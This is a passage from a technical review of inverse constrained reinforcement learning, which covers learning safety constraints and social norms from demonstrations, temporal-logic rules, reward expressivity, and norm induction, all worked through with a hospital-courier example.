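If a courier's trolley has weak brakes and the courier never hits the bed, the recordings will never show the trolley moving at 2 m/s less than 2 metres from the bed. A program that learns from these recordings will mark all such states as forbidden, although the only rule is not to hit the bed. The forbidden zone it learns therefore partly reflects the trolley's weak brakes.

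Qadri and colleagues first proved that demonstrations can't distinguish the failure set from the tube. An expert who never enters the failure set never enters the tube, because failure would follow, and an expert who avoids the tube also avoids the failure set inside it. The best policies are therefore the same whichever region the expert is trying to avoid.

They then proved that an ideal learner finds the tube. The program starts with no constraint and trains a policy that is partly random, so it visits every state at least occasionally. The expert is also partly random and visits every state outside the tube, but none inside it. The best classifier for telling the two apart gives each state the score

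c(s) = log(ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s)),

where ρ is how often each of them visits the state. If the learner visits a state twice as often as the expert, the score is about 0.7. Inside the tube, the expert's share is zero and the score is infinite. The states with infinite scores are exactly those in the tube, and an ideal program finds them in a single round.

The proof assumes that the expert visits every safe state. If the data were ten recorded corridor trips, the unused basement would also get an infinite score, whether or not it is safe. Recordings of many tasks make the assumption more realistic, because together the experts are likely to visit most of the safe states. The definition of the tube allows for the worst possible disturbance, such as a gust of wind towards an obstacle, so the expert must plan for that too. A less cautious expert might enter the tube on a calm day and come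 out unharmed.

To see how closely a real program approaches this ideal, Qadri and colleagues simulated a car driving around a circular obstacle. They collected about 200 demonstrations for each of two versions of the car and trained Kim and colleagues' multi-task method on each set. They also calculated the true tubes with a standard solver, which must be given the obstacle's location.

Both cars had a normal forward speed of 0.6, which the agile car could change by up to 1.5 in either direction and the sluggish car by only up to 0.7. When facing the obstacle, the agile car could therefore reverse at 0.9, fast enough to overcome disturbances that could push either car by up to 0.6 along each axis. The sluggish car could reverse at only 0.1. The sluggish car's true tube was visibly larger than the agile car's, and so was the constraint the program learned from its demonstrations. Both learned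 constraints resembled the true tubes, with some errors where there were few demonstrations.

The researchers suggest that earlier studies overlooked this effect because they mostly used agile robots. If a robot can stop or turn almost at once, its tube is nearly the same as the failure set.

### Taking the constraint to another machine

A constraint learned from a machine that brakes slowly is too strict for one that brakes quickly. If the hospital's robot can brake at 4 m/s² but learns from couriers whose trolleys brake at 1 m/s², it will keep 2 metres from the bed when moving at 2 m/s, although half a metre would be enough. To come as close as half a metre, it would have to slow to 1 m/s. The stricter constraint slows the robot down but doesn't endanger anyone. In a narrow ward, it could leave the robot with no permitted route.

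Now suppose the couriers have good brakes and the robot has poor ones. At 2 m/s and 1 metre from the bed, the robot is outside the learned zone but can no longer stop before the bed. If it only checks its current state, it will start braking at the edge of the zone, half a metre from the bed, and hit the bed at about 1.7 m/s. If it plans ahead with an accurate model of its own brakes, it will predict that it is bound to enter the zone, and will slow down earlier.

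Qadri and colleagues agree that this transfer loses nothing if the demonstrator is so agile that its tube is just the failure set. They say that a moderately agile demonstrator would make a sluggish robot too cautious, but the trolley example contradicts this. A robot that keeps its own stopping distance of v²/2 and then brakes will never enter the smaller zone of v²/8 learned from the couriers, so the learned zone doesn't make it more cautious. The same is true whenever the demonstrator's tube lies inside the robot's, as in their comparison, because a robot outside its own tube can by definition stay outside it, and so outside anything within it.

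A robot can still be unnecessarily cautious when its strengths differ from the demonstrator's. For example, a demonstrator that can swerve but barely brake is in danger of hitting a wide wall at a distance where a robot with good brakes could easily stop. The robot would then avoid states that are dangerous only for the demonstrator.

As a remedy, Qadri and colleagues propose learning a constraint from each of several machines and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. This should bring the result closer to the failure set, although they haven't tested it. With three trolleys that stop from 2 m/s in 2 metres, 1 metre and half a metre, the shared forbidden zone is half a metre, the same as the best trolley's, so the other two add nothing. Combining machines helps more when they fail in different ways, as with one that swerves and one that brakes. However, if one of the learned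 constraints wrongly marks a dangerous state as safe, the combined constraint will allow it.

IRL researchers have found a similar benefit from variety. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier results showing that a learned reward can transfer to new dynamics if the demonstrations come from sufficiently different ones. Its method first tries each available environment in turn, then requests demonstrations wherever they would most reduce uncertainty about the reward. This greatly reduced the number of demonstrations needed. A constraint learner could perhaps choose machines the same way, and learn more from one that swerves than from a third trolley with slightly different brakes.

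Slow demonstrations offer a simpler check. At 0.2 m/s, even the trolley with poor brakes stops within 2 centimetres. If couriers moving at that speed still stay a metre from the bed, their brakes can't explain it, and there may be a rule about disturbing patients. If they come right up to the bed when moving slowly, the 2-metre gap at full speed was only a stopping distance. This check works for machines that can slow down safely, but not for an aeroplane, which has to keep moving to stay in the air.

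Designers can also restrict the form of the constraint. If they know that the rule concerns position only, the program can't mark a combination of position and speed as forbidden. Zhang and colleagues include a separate multiplier for the system's equations of motion at every time step, so their program can attribute early braking to the trolley's momentum and place the limit where the expert stops. This requires a good model of the demonstrator's machine, since errors in it also affect the recovered constraint.

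### Using the tube as a safety filter

For a robot that moves in the same way as the demonstrator, learning the tube is an advantage, because a list of failures doesn't tell the robot when to start braking. Engineers often handle this with a control barrier function, B, which is positive in safe states and falls to zero at the edge of the safe region. A safety filter then changes the robot's planned action as little as possible to satisfy

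dB/dt ≥ −αB,

where α is a positive number. The closer the robot is to the edge, the more slowly B may fall, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

For the trolley with poor brakes, B could be the distance to the bed minus the stopping distance, d − v²/2. With α = 1, the rule limits the trolley's acceleration to at most B/v − 1. When the trolley is moving at 2 m/s and is 6 metres from the bed, B is 4 and it may accelerate at up to 1 m/s². At the same speed, it must brake at 0.5 m/s² or more when it is 3 metres away, and as hard as it can at 2 metres.

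Engineers can calculate such functions when they know the failure set. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* covers cases where they don't, such as tailgating, where "too close" is hard to define. The method starts with a controller that pursues the goal and ignores safety, a model of how the system moves, and demonstrations by a safe expert. It learns a constraint that separates the expert's states from those its own controller visits. It then uses this constraint to label new simulated trips as safe or unsafe, and trains a neural network barrier function on the labels.

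The table gives 2025 results for four simulated systems. Each entry shows the share of trips that reached the goal, followed in brackets by the share that ended in a collision or other failure. "Edge of the data" is an earlier method that treats the boundary of the region the expert visited as unsafe. "True labels" is a filter trained with knowledge of the failure set.

| System | Learned constraint | Edge of the data | True labels |
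|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop at once | 81% (0%) | 10% (0%) | 86% (0%) |
| Balancing a pendulum | 99.8% (0.2%) | 95% (5%) | 99.4% (0.6%) |
| Car at a fixed speed | 98% (2%) | 6% (69%) | 99.6% (0.3%) |
| Quadcopter | 77% (17%) | 0% (75%) | 98% (1.5%) |

The learned constraint worked nearly as well as the true labels for the pendulum and the car, but the quadcopter still crashed on about one trip in six. This was partly due to a shortcut that the researchers used to speed up training, and without it the crash rate fell to 9%. Much of the new method's advantage over the earlier one probably comes from using information about where the goal-seeking controller would have gone, which shows what the expert gave up. The earlier method lacked this information.

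The filter also depends on a threshold for how suspicious a state must be before the program labels it unsafe. The researchers used values from 0.3 to 0.6 for different systems and found that a poor choice could badly affect the results. They suggest trying several values and keeping the one that performs best on validation data. This is easy in a simulator that records every crash, but engineers who can't define tailgating would need people to judge in which test drives the car followed too closely.

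## Can norms that depend on what happened before be learned?

Many process norms, such as knocking before you enter or keeping a promise, depend on earlier events. A trolley's position and speed show whether it can still stop, but not whether the courier pushing it has asked to come in. Most ICRL methods evaluate each state-action pair separately. Scobee and Sastry, for example, define a constraint as a set of state-action pairs, although they point out that step-by-step rewards can't capture objectives such as "do this before that".

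Suppose another hospital lets couriers cross a patient's room if they knock first. Crossing unannounced takes 4 steps, knocking and then crossing takes 5, and the corridor takes 6. There is no basement route. In all five recordings, the courier knocks and then crosses. To a program without memory, entering the room is the same step from the same doorway whether or not the courier has knocked. Every recording contains that step, so the program can't forbid it. It could forbid only the unused corridor, but doing so would reduce the divergence by 0.094, just under Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.1, so it forbids nothing. With a slightly lower threshold, it would forbid the corridor, which is the only route that doesn't disturb the patient.

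One bit of memory that records whether the courier has knocked solves the problem. It splits the doorway into two states, and the program can forbid entering from the one where the courier hasn't knocked. The table shows the probabilities under the maximum entropy model with β = 1, counting at most one knock per trip.

| Route | Steps | Nothing forbidden | Entering without having knocked forbidden |
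|---|---|---|---|
| Cross unannounced | 4 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Knock, then cross | 5 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Corridor | 6 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

The ban raises the probability of five knocking trips from about 0.0009 to 0.21, and the greedy search would find it at once.

The robot needs the bit too. Without it, the robot has to choose between knocking and entering with the same probabilities every time it stands at the door, even if it has just knocked. To enter unannounced on only 5% of trips, it would have to knock 19 times per trip on average.

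### Giving the program a memory

Adding facts about the past to the state lets existing methods work unchanged, but each yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states. A map with 100 places and ten such facts has 102,400 states. Recording the whole past is far worse, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the trip. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) use the established name for this problem, the "curse of history", in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*.

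Another option is to score whole trajectories. The program checks a finished trip and gives it a cost of 1 if the courier entered without knocking. This can express any rule about order, but the score comes only at the end and doesn't show which step was wrong.

An automaton is a more compact form of memory. It has a short list of modes and switches between them when certain events happen. For the knocking rule, it needs three modes: "not knocked", "knocked" and "rule broken". A knock switches it from "not knocked" to "knocked", and leaving the room switches it back. Entering the room in the "not knocked" mode switches it to "rule broken", where it stays. The program combines the automaton with the map, so each state is a place paired with a mode. This takes three copies of the map, however long the trip is.

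Temporal logic is a language for writing rules that depend on what happened before. It extends ordinary logic with words about time, such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Some versions also include "once" and "since", which refer to the past. Software can translate a formula into an automaton.

| Norm | What the program must remember | The norm as a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Knock before you enter | Whether you have knocked | Always: if you enter, you have once knocked |
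| Wash your hands after the isolation ward, before you touch another patient | Whether you have washed since you left the ward | Always: if you touch a patient and were once in the ward, you have not been there since you washed |
| Return what you borrow | Whether you still have it | Always: if you borrow something, you eventually return it |

The first formula accepts a knock from an earlier visit, which the automaton above does not. "Don't enter until you have knocked" is stricter than the first formula, because the usual "until" also requires the knock to happen eventually. A courier who takes the corridor and never knocks would break the rule. No single step breaks the borrowing norm, so the program can detect a violation only when the recording ends and the object is still missing.

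### Searching for a rule that fits

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used temporal logic to teach a simulated robot not to recharge while wet. The robot moved on a grid with coloured tiles for lava, water, drying and charging. It started with the rules that it should reach a charger and avoid lava. Five demonstrations showed it a further rule, that after stepping in water it should go to a drying tile before charging. This rule has the same form as the hand-washing rule in the table.

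They scored each candidate rule by comparing the demonstrations with random behaviour. If a share p of the demonstrations and a share q of random trips obey the rule, its score is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

provided that p is at least q. If every demonstration obeys the rule, this is simply −ln q, so a rule that random trips rarely obey scores highly. Unlike the greedy search for bans, this method can accept a rule that some demonstrations break. Suppose one rule holds in nine of ten demonstrations and 30% of random trips, and another in all ten demonstrations and 50% of random trips. The first scores 0.79 and the second 0.69, so the program chooses the first despite the violation.

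Because the program compares the demonstrations with random trips, it also needs no reward. However, the highest-scoring possible rule would be "do exactly what the demonstrators did", so the researchers restricted the candidates to 930 formulas produced by a small grammar. If two rules fit the same demonstrations and one implies the other, the stricter one never scores lower, so the program can skip the looser one. With this shortcut, it had to work out the random share for only 172 candidates. It took about 95 seconds and returned exactly the intended rule.

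The program could then join the new rule to the old ones with "and", whereas the effect of adding two rewards depends on their relative sizes. The researchers also showed that a learned reward can fail when the environment changes. They used IRL to learn a reward for charging and avoiding lava, then removed a charging tile, and the best path under that reward ran through the lava. But they tested the logical method on only one small grid, with a list of candidate rules that included the right one.

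Later work dealt with some of these limits. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) switched to causal entropy, the same remedy that stops a program from assuming that couriers can control whether the lift is waiting. It also stored possible trips compactly, which cut the running time from exponential to polynomial in the length of a trip. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) addressed the fixed list of candidates by turning the search into a series of smaller problems, such as finding a small automaton that accepts some example sequences and rejects others.

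### When the simplest rule drops the process

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, searched a much larger space of formulas. Their program looked for formulas that begin with "always", fit the demonstrations better than they fit random behaviour, and use few symbols. It started with 100 formulas and improved them over 50 generations by swapping and changing their parts, a technique called genetic programming.

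The researchers measured how badly a trip breaks a rule by counting the fewest time steps that would have to be deleted from the recording for the rest to obey it, with later steps counting less. A courier who forgets to knock at one door out of three therefore scores better than one who forgets at all three.

Their first test had a good state and a bad state. The demonstrator always tried to reach the good state but succeeded only 1% of the time. When the program used only the resulting states, it found the true rule, "always be in the good state", in 2 of 20 runs. In the other 18, it returned a formula that nothing could satisfy, which had the same score. When it used the demonstrator's actions instead, it found the true rule in all 20 runs, because the actions showed what the demonstrator was trying to do even when the attempt failed.

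The second test matters more for process norms. A cleaning robot with a small battery followed the rule "keep vacuuming until the room is clean", stopping when it had to recharge. In all 20 runs, the program instead returned "the room is always clean" and "the room is always eventually clean", which are shorter and explain the behaviour about as well. Kasenberg and Scheutz write that these formulas arguably describe the robot better than the true rule, because they would lead to identical behaviour. That is reasonable for this task, but the true rule was about how to clean and the learned ones are about the result, so the preference for short formulas replaced a process norm with an outcome. If someone later gave the robot a way to hide the dirt, the true and learned rules might lead to different behaviour.

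Each run that used actions took about nine hours, although the task had only 77 states. Kasenberg and Scheutz also acknowledge that a reward could have expressed the true rule in both tests, so their experiments don't show that temporal logic was necessary.

### Readable rules without a memory

Logic can also make constraints easier to read without adding any memory. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) combines the greedy search for bans with inductive logic programming, which finds general rules that separate positive from negative examples. The method uses each ban that the search finds as a negative example and the recorded steps as positive ones. It then forbids everything the resulting rule excludes and repeats the process.

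One test was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A planner without this rule makes an illegal stack, and the program marks one of the resulting positions as forbidden. The logical rule then extends the ban to similar positions, so the program doesn't have to find them one by one. In a traffic simulator, the program learned rules for traffic lights and for giving way to cars from the right. A new learner that started with these rules trained faster and never broke the norms, and the rules also transferred to similar environments.

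These rules still apply to one state and action at a time. That is enough for a red light, which a driver can see when deciding, but it would not be enough for a junction where drivers go in the order they arrived.

*Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, a related workshop paper by Baert, Leroux and Simoens, also leaves rules about time to later work. Its program described a forbidden region of a map with the rule x < 10.9 and y > 7.6. The overlap between the learned and true regions was 86% of their combined area. This fell to 67% when 20% of the demonstrations broke the rule, and to 40% when 30% did. Such a rule is easier to read and check than a neural network's scores.

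### Learning the order and the policy together

Work on norms that depend on history has remained somewhat separate from the rest of ICRL. The survey by Liu and colleagues, for example, has no heading for memory. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) combines the two by adding temporal logic to Kim and colleagues' game between a constraint player and a policy player.

The constraint player uses a genetic search. A formula's score is the share of the learner's earlier trips that break it, minus a penalty for length. If any expert trip breaks the formula, that share counts as zero. For a robot whose state has 10 numbers, there are 860 basic formulas, such as "this number always stays below some limit". The search starts with a sample of them and some random variations, combines them into longer formulas, and tunes the limits.

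The policy player then has to earn reward while obeying the formula. It runs the formula's automaton alongside the robot and gives each step the average cost of the stored trips that contain it. Suppose half of the stored trips enter the patient's room unannounced and half knock first. Entering without knocking then has a cost of 1, and entering after a knock has a cost of 0. Without the automaton, both would have a cost of 0.5. Even with the automaton, leaving the ward has a cost of 0.5 because every trip starts that way, so the method assigns some cost to harmless steps.

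Cho and colleagues tested four rules, using 20 demonstrations for each navigation task and 100 for each of the other tasks. To check the learned formulas separately from the robot's ability to follow them, they counted how many trips that obeyed the learned formula broke the true one. The table shows results for one example of each rule.

| Task | True rule | Trips that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Always avoid red, and avoid blue until you reach green | 1.3% |
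| Navigation | Visit red, green and blue in that order | 18.5% |
| Wiping a surface | Press firmly between two points and avoid contact elsewhere | 0% |
| Inserting a peg | Keep the peg against the hole and the gripper while tilting it in | 11.2% |

Following the formulas in new environments was harder. On the peg task, 63% of trips broke the true rule at least once, though mostly by tiny amounts. The paper partly attributes this to its use of a Lagrange multiplier, which lets the robot trade small violations for reward. With one exception, the comparison methods all broke the rules on more than 85% of trips in new environments. The exception was an IRL method on the wiping task that often got stuck at the start. A real robot arm also inserted pegs into holes at three new angles after four hours of practice on each.

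The comparison included three ICRL methods, which received the same features but no memory. Without memory, they could not represent the rules, so their failure confirms that memory is necessary. The comparison doesn't show how well they would have done with the right bit added to the state, which would be a fairer test of whether the search through formulas is worthwhile.

Two other recent papers build on logical rules. *Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Deane and Ray, 2025) attaches weights to logical constraints so that a program can handle conflicting norms. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (Borys and Stepanova, 2026) argues that demonstrations should teach a robot a task's structure as well as how to carry it out.

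### What step-by-step rewards can't express

A Markov reward depends only on the current step. If the state doesn't record whether the robot has knocked, no such reward can teach it to knock once and then enter. Suppose the designers give a bonus for each knock. A knock takes one step, so the bonus must be more than 1 to make the robot knock. But after knocking, the robot is in the same state as before, so it gets more reward by knocking again and never enters.

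Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied this kind of limit in general. They defined tasks in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each definition, they proved that there is a task in some environment that no Markov reward can express. They also gave efficient procedures that find a suitable reward or show that none exists. Their theorem applies to particular combinations of task and environment, and they stress that rewards can express many tasks.

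In one of their examples, put in hospital terms, a robot may cross either of two patients' rooms on a trip, but not both. If crossing neither room, only the first, or only the second must all be equally good, then each crossing must be worth zero, so crossing both is just as good. If the acceptable plans only have to be better than the unacceptable one, a small penalty for each crossing is enough. An average budget of one crossing per trip permits all three acceptable plans without ranking them and rules out always crossing both. However, a robot could also meet this budget by crossing both rooms on half its trips and neither on the rest.

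*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives an exact condition for when a Markov reward can make a given set of policies, and no others, optimal. Such a reward exists if and only if the set consists of all policies that choose from a fixed list of permitted actions in each state. No Markov reward can therefore express the task "always go in the same direction", because a policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies would also have to be optimal, even if it changes direction.

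Suppose the robot goes round two wards, and the staff want it to go round both in the same direction so that they know where to expect it. Either direction is acceptable, so both must be on the list for each ward. But the robot may then go clockwise round the first ward and anticlockwise round the second.

This result also applies to a step-by-step cost with a hard limit, because a ban on state-action pairs is also a list of permitted actions for each state. Soft constraints can express a little more. The designers could require the number of clockwise trips to be the same in both wards on average, which excludes a robot that always goes opposite ways. But a robot that tosses a coin to choose its direction in each ward also meets this requirement, and it goes opposite ways half the time. Soft constraints can also make a random mixture the best policy, as with the courier's 20% allowance,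 whereas the test confirms that no Markov reward can make a mixture the only optimal policy.

The solution in the two-ward example is to record in the state which way the robot went round the first ward. Either a ban or a penalty can then enforce the norm. The theorems therefore don't show that constraints have a general advantage over rewards for norms that depend on history, since both need the same memory.

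*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares ways of stating goals. Temporal logic and reward machines, which attach rewards to an automaton, can express some rankings of policies that Markov rewards can't. But when the environment and policy are both deterministic, a temporal-logic formula can only sort policies into those that satisfy it and those that don't, so it can't rank three policies from best to worst, as a Markov reward sometimes can. For example, a formula that requires knocking would not distinguish between two couriers who enter without knocking, even if only one of them apologises.

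### Who chooses what to remember?

All these methods start from events or features that a person has chosen. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues gave their program four tile colours and a grammar. Cho and colleagues supplied features related to the true rules, such as the distance to the nearest red region. In Baert's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior*, which includes the traffic experiments, the background knowledge and the set of possible rules are "manually engineered". A program that learns an automaton can determine the number of modes, but a person still has to choose which events the automaton reacts to.

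If the list leaves out the relevant event, the program may learn a similar rule that is wrong. Suppose the couriers knock and wait for an answer, but the recordings include only the knock. The rule "enter only after knocking" fits every trip, but a robot that follows it will knock and walk in on a patient who has just said no. More recordings can't correct this if they also leave out the answer.

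A longer list makes that mistake less likely but gives the program many more rules to choose from. With one yes-or-no fact about the past, there are two possible histories at the door. A rule can allow or forbid entry after each, so there are four possible rules. With three facts there are 256, and with five there are more than 4 billion. Preferring short rules narrows the choice, but that preference also replaced "keep vacuuming until the room is clean" with "the room is always clean".

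The designers also have to decide how far back the program's memory goes. Most programs start each recorded trip with an empty memory. If a courier promised a patient yesterday to look in again, today's recording shows only a detour to that patient's room, and the program has to attribute the detour to something else.

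## What has been learned about the norms people follow?

Most experiments on learning constraints involve obstacles, speed limits or fixed sequences of steps. A smaller group of studies addresses social and ethical norms, such as not harming others, staying off someone else's land and paying people for their help. This research has produced useful methods but very little data from people. Scobee and Sastry's 16 volunteers only walked around an obstacle. The expert driver in the highway tests was a program, as were the demonstrators in the main experiments on ethical norms.

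### Teaching Pac-Man to spare the ghosts

*Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a program could learn an ethical rule from recorded games of Pac-Man. The player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Eating a capsule lets the player briefly eat the ghosts for 200 points each. The recorded games followed a rule against eating ghosts, which lowers the highest possible score from 2,170 to 1,370.

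Their system has three parts. IRL learns a reward from the demonstrations, and the program trains a rule-following policy on that reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a second policy on the game's own points. A switch then decides at every step which of the two policies to use. The switch is a contextual bandit, a program that learns which of a few options works best in each situation. Here, it knows only how far away the nearest edible ghost is. After each step it receives the score

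λ(r_C + γV_C) + (1 − λ)(r_R + γV_R),

where r_C is the learned reward for the step, r_R is the game's reward, and each V is the estimated future total from the next state. The designer chooses λ, which sets how much the demonstrated behaviour matters compared with points.

In these 2018 tests, the points policy averaged 1,676 points. The rule-following policy averaged 1,269 and ate only three ghosts in 100 games. With the switch, the player ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or less and almost none when it was above 0.22. At moderate values of λ, the switch used the rule-following policy whenever a ghost was edible and the points policy the rest of the time. The researchers kept the two policies separate mainly so that an observer could see which one was in control.

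The demonstrations came from a program trained with a 1,000-point penalty for eating a ghost. To imitate human error, the researchers replaced 3% of its moves with random ones. They also ran IRL on ordinary play as a check. The table shows the learned rewards, multiplied by 1,000.

| Event | Points in the game | Learned from ordinary play | Learned from play that spares ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|
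| Eating a dot | 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Winning | 500 | 139 | 55 |
| Eating a ghost | 200 | 282 | −971 |
| Losing | −500 | −949 | −234 |

The learned ghost reward has the right sign in both cases, but its size doesn't reliably show how much the ghosts matter. In the game, a ghost is worth less than half as much as a win, while in the reward learned from ordinary play it is worth twice as much. The two rewards still lead to nearly the same play.

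The last column also mixes the rule with the game, since it rewards dots and wins as well as penalising eaten ghosts. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object that this leaves no principled basis for calling the resulting behaviour moral. They think a system needs a separate moral reward, so that we can tell which actions are morally better and which merely score more points. ICRL partly achieves this separation by holding the game's points fixed and learning only what the points don't explain. However, what it learns could still include habits and dislikes.

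Even a cleanly separated rule can be interpreted in more than one way. Neufeld's written norm of benevolence produced the same ghost-sparing behaviour, so someone watching the game couldn't tell whether the player was following "don't eat ghosts" or "be benevolent". The two norms would lead to different behaviour only if the game offered another way to hurt someone.

### Imitating human trade-offs

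People sometimes break a rule when enough is at stake. In *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) wanted a program to learn soft constraints and weigh them against its goal as a person would. Their opening example is a driver deciding whether to break the speed limit in an emergency.

The method subtracts a learned penalty from the known reward. Like Baert and colleagues' later method, it adjusts the penalty on each feature until that feature appears as often in the model as in the demonstrations. The features here are a cell's position, its colour and the direction of a move.

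The program can also convert each penalty w into a probability that the step is forbidden:

1 / (1 + exp(−(w − σ)/σ)),

where σ measures how much the rewards vary. A penalty equal to σ gives a probability of 0.5, and one three times as large gives 0.88. A step with no penalty still gets 0.27, so these numbers are better for ranking steps than as literal probabilities.

The tests used 9-by-9 grids. An agent lost 4 points for each straight step and 50 for breaking a constraint, and gained 10 for reaching the goal. In most tests, each move had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one. On a grid with hard constraints and predictable moves, a constraint counted as found if its probability was at least 0.6. With few demonstrations, the method made fewer false inferences than Scobee and Sastry's, and with more demonstrations it did about as well.

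Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, tested whether the penalties carry over to new grids. They learned penalties from 50 demonstrations on one grid, then moved the start, the goal, the coloured cells and the forbidden cells. Across 50 random grids, a program that began with the old penalties learned faster from 50 new demonstrations and earned more reward than one that began without them.

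To model the trade-offs, the 2021 work used multi-alternative decision field theory, a psychological model of how people choose. At each moment, the decision-maker attends to only one consideration, such as taste or health when choosing lunch. They compare each option with the average of the others on that consideration, add the result to the option's running preference score, and then may switch to the other consideration. Similar options lower each other's scores. The decision-maker chooses the option with the highest score when time runs out, or the first to reach a threshold.

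This model can represent some choices that a simple average can't. The table restates one of Glazier and colleagues' examples in hospital terms. It gives each option's probability under a policy that only pursues the task, a policy that also follows the learned constraints, and an average with 55% of the weight on the task.

| Option | Task policy | Rule-following policy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
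| Cross the room unannounced | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Knock, then cross | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Take the corridor | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Whatever the weights, the average never makes knocking the most likely choice. People often favour such compromises, and decision field theory can reproduce this.

On 100 random grids, the program based on decision field theory took shorter paths, broke fewer constraints and incurred lower penalties than the one based on averaging. But the demonstrators were simulated in both papers, and the researchers left tests with human decision-makers for later. Shorter paths and fewer violations show that the program was efficient, but they are a poor measure of how closely it resembles people, who are often inefficient.

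The tests didn't include an emergency either. The penalty was 50 for breaking a constraint and 4 for each step, so breaking one was worthwhile only if it saved at least 13 straight steps, and few detours on a 9-by-9 grid are that long. The researchers also set the balance of attention between goal and rules by hand and kept it fixed throughout each journey. A driver presumably pays less attention to the speed limit when taking someone to hospital than when going shopping, so the program would have to learn how the balance depends on the reason for the trip.

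Breaking a norm can also create new duties, such as leaving a note after taking a ladder without asking. These duties can arise even when breaking the norm was right. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss the example of a person who misses dinner with a friend to save a drowning child and still feels the need to apologise for breaking the promise.

### When demonstrators break the rules

A method that learns only outright bans can't infer one that any demonstrator broke, but a soft constraint can absorb violations. Suppose 20 couriers make 50 trips each and cross the room on 50 of the 1,000 trips, saving 2 steps each time. Under the maximum entropy model with β = 1, couriers with no reason to avoid the room would cross on 88% of trips. A penalty of

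w = 2 + ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 4.9

brings the expected share down to the observed 5%. The model now fits the recordings, but at least three different situations could have produced them:

| What happened | Pattern in the recordings | May the robot cross? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is occasionally careless | Each courier crosses two or three times | No |
| One courier ignores the rule | One courier makes all 50 crossings | No |
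| The hospital allows crossings with urgent samples | Every crossing involves an urgent sample | Yes, with urgent samples |

If the program pools the trips and ignores what the couriers carried, it learns the same penalty in all three cases. That penalty reflects how often couriers comply when crossing saves 2 steps. It predicts far more crossings when the saving grows, as it would for a dislike, although careless couriers might cross no more often. A 5% budget has a different problem, because a robot would deliberately use the whole allowance, making the couriers' lapses its policy.

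Separating the recordings by person and by cargo would distinguish the three cases. In 2018, Noothigattu and colleagues suggested separating demonstrations by user, because people may have their own versions of acceptable behaviour. But separating them by person wouldn't show whether the courier who always crosses is breaking the rule or has special permission.

If most people break a rule, even detailed recordings of their behaviour may be misleading. Suppose 70% of drivers do 110 km/h on a road with a limit of 100. A program that treats typical driving as acceptable will estimate the limit at about 110. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis that reviews methods for detecting norms, mentions the distinction between descriptive norms, which emerge from what people do, and injunctive norms, which people explicitly reinforce. A soft constraint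 learned from behaviour alone is closer to a descriptive norm. People's reactions are better evidence of injunctive norms. If nurses reprimand couriers after 40 of the 50 crossings and after none of the 950 corridor trips, the hospital has a rule, no matter how many people ignore it.

### Watching a whole group

A norm usually applies to many people with different aims, so a program can learn more by watching a group than by watching one person. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, simulated a small society of agents who eat apples. Apples grow back more slowly when the nearby river is polluted, and some orchards belong to particular agents. The possible norms include prohibitions, such as not taking apples from someone else's land, and obligations. For example, a cleaner must clean the river within 20 steps once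 it is more than 30% dirty, and a farmer must pay the cleaner in apples.

The learner assumes that everyone pursues their own interests while following the same set of norms. It has a list of 68 candidate norms and starts with a low belief in each. Whenever another agent acts, it updates each belief with Bayes' rule:

new belief in a norm ∝ old belief × probability of the action if the norm holds.

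To calculate that probability, the learner plans from the other agent's point of view, as if the candidate were the only norm. Actions with higher expected value are more likely, and violating the norm lowers that value.

In the hospital, suppose three couriers on different errands each pass up a 2-step shortcut through the room. If the room is open, a noisy courier does this about 12% of the time, so each observation multiplies the odds of a ban by about 8.4. If the learner initially gave the ban a 5% probability, the three observations raise it to 97%.

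In the 2024 experiments, the learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps and learned most of their five norms. Earlier methods that learned from punishment by trial and error needed millions of steps. The table shows how the learner's conclusions changed over time. A norm counts as inferred once the learner's belief in it reached 95%.

| Steps watched | Share of the true norms found | Share of the inferred norms that were true |
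|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25% | 47% |
| 150 | 57% | 43% |
| 225 | 79% | 34% |
| 300 | 83% | 32% |

By the end, about two-thirds of the inferred norms were false. When the agents followed only one norm, 94% were false. Both figures work out to roughly nine false norms, which suggests that these came more from the environment and the list of candidates than from the agents' behavior.

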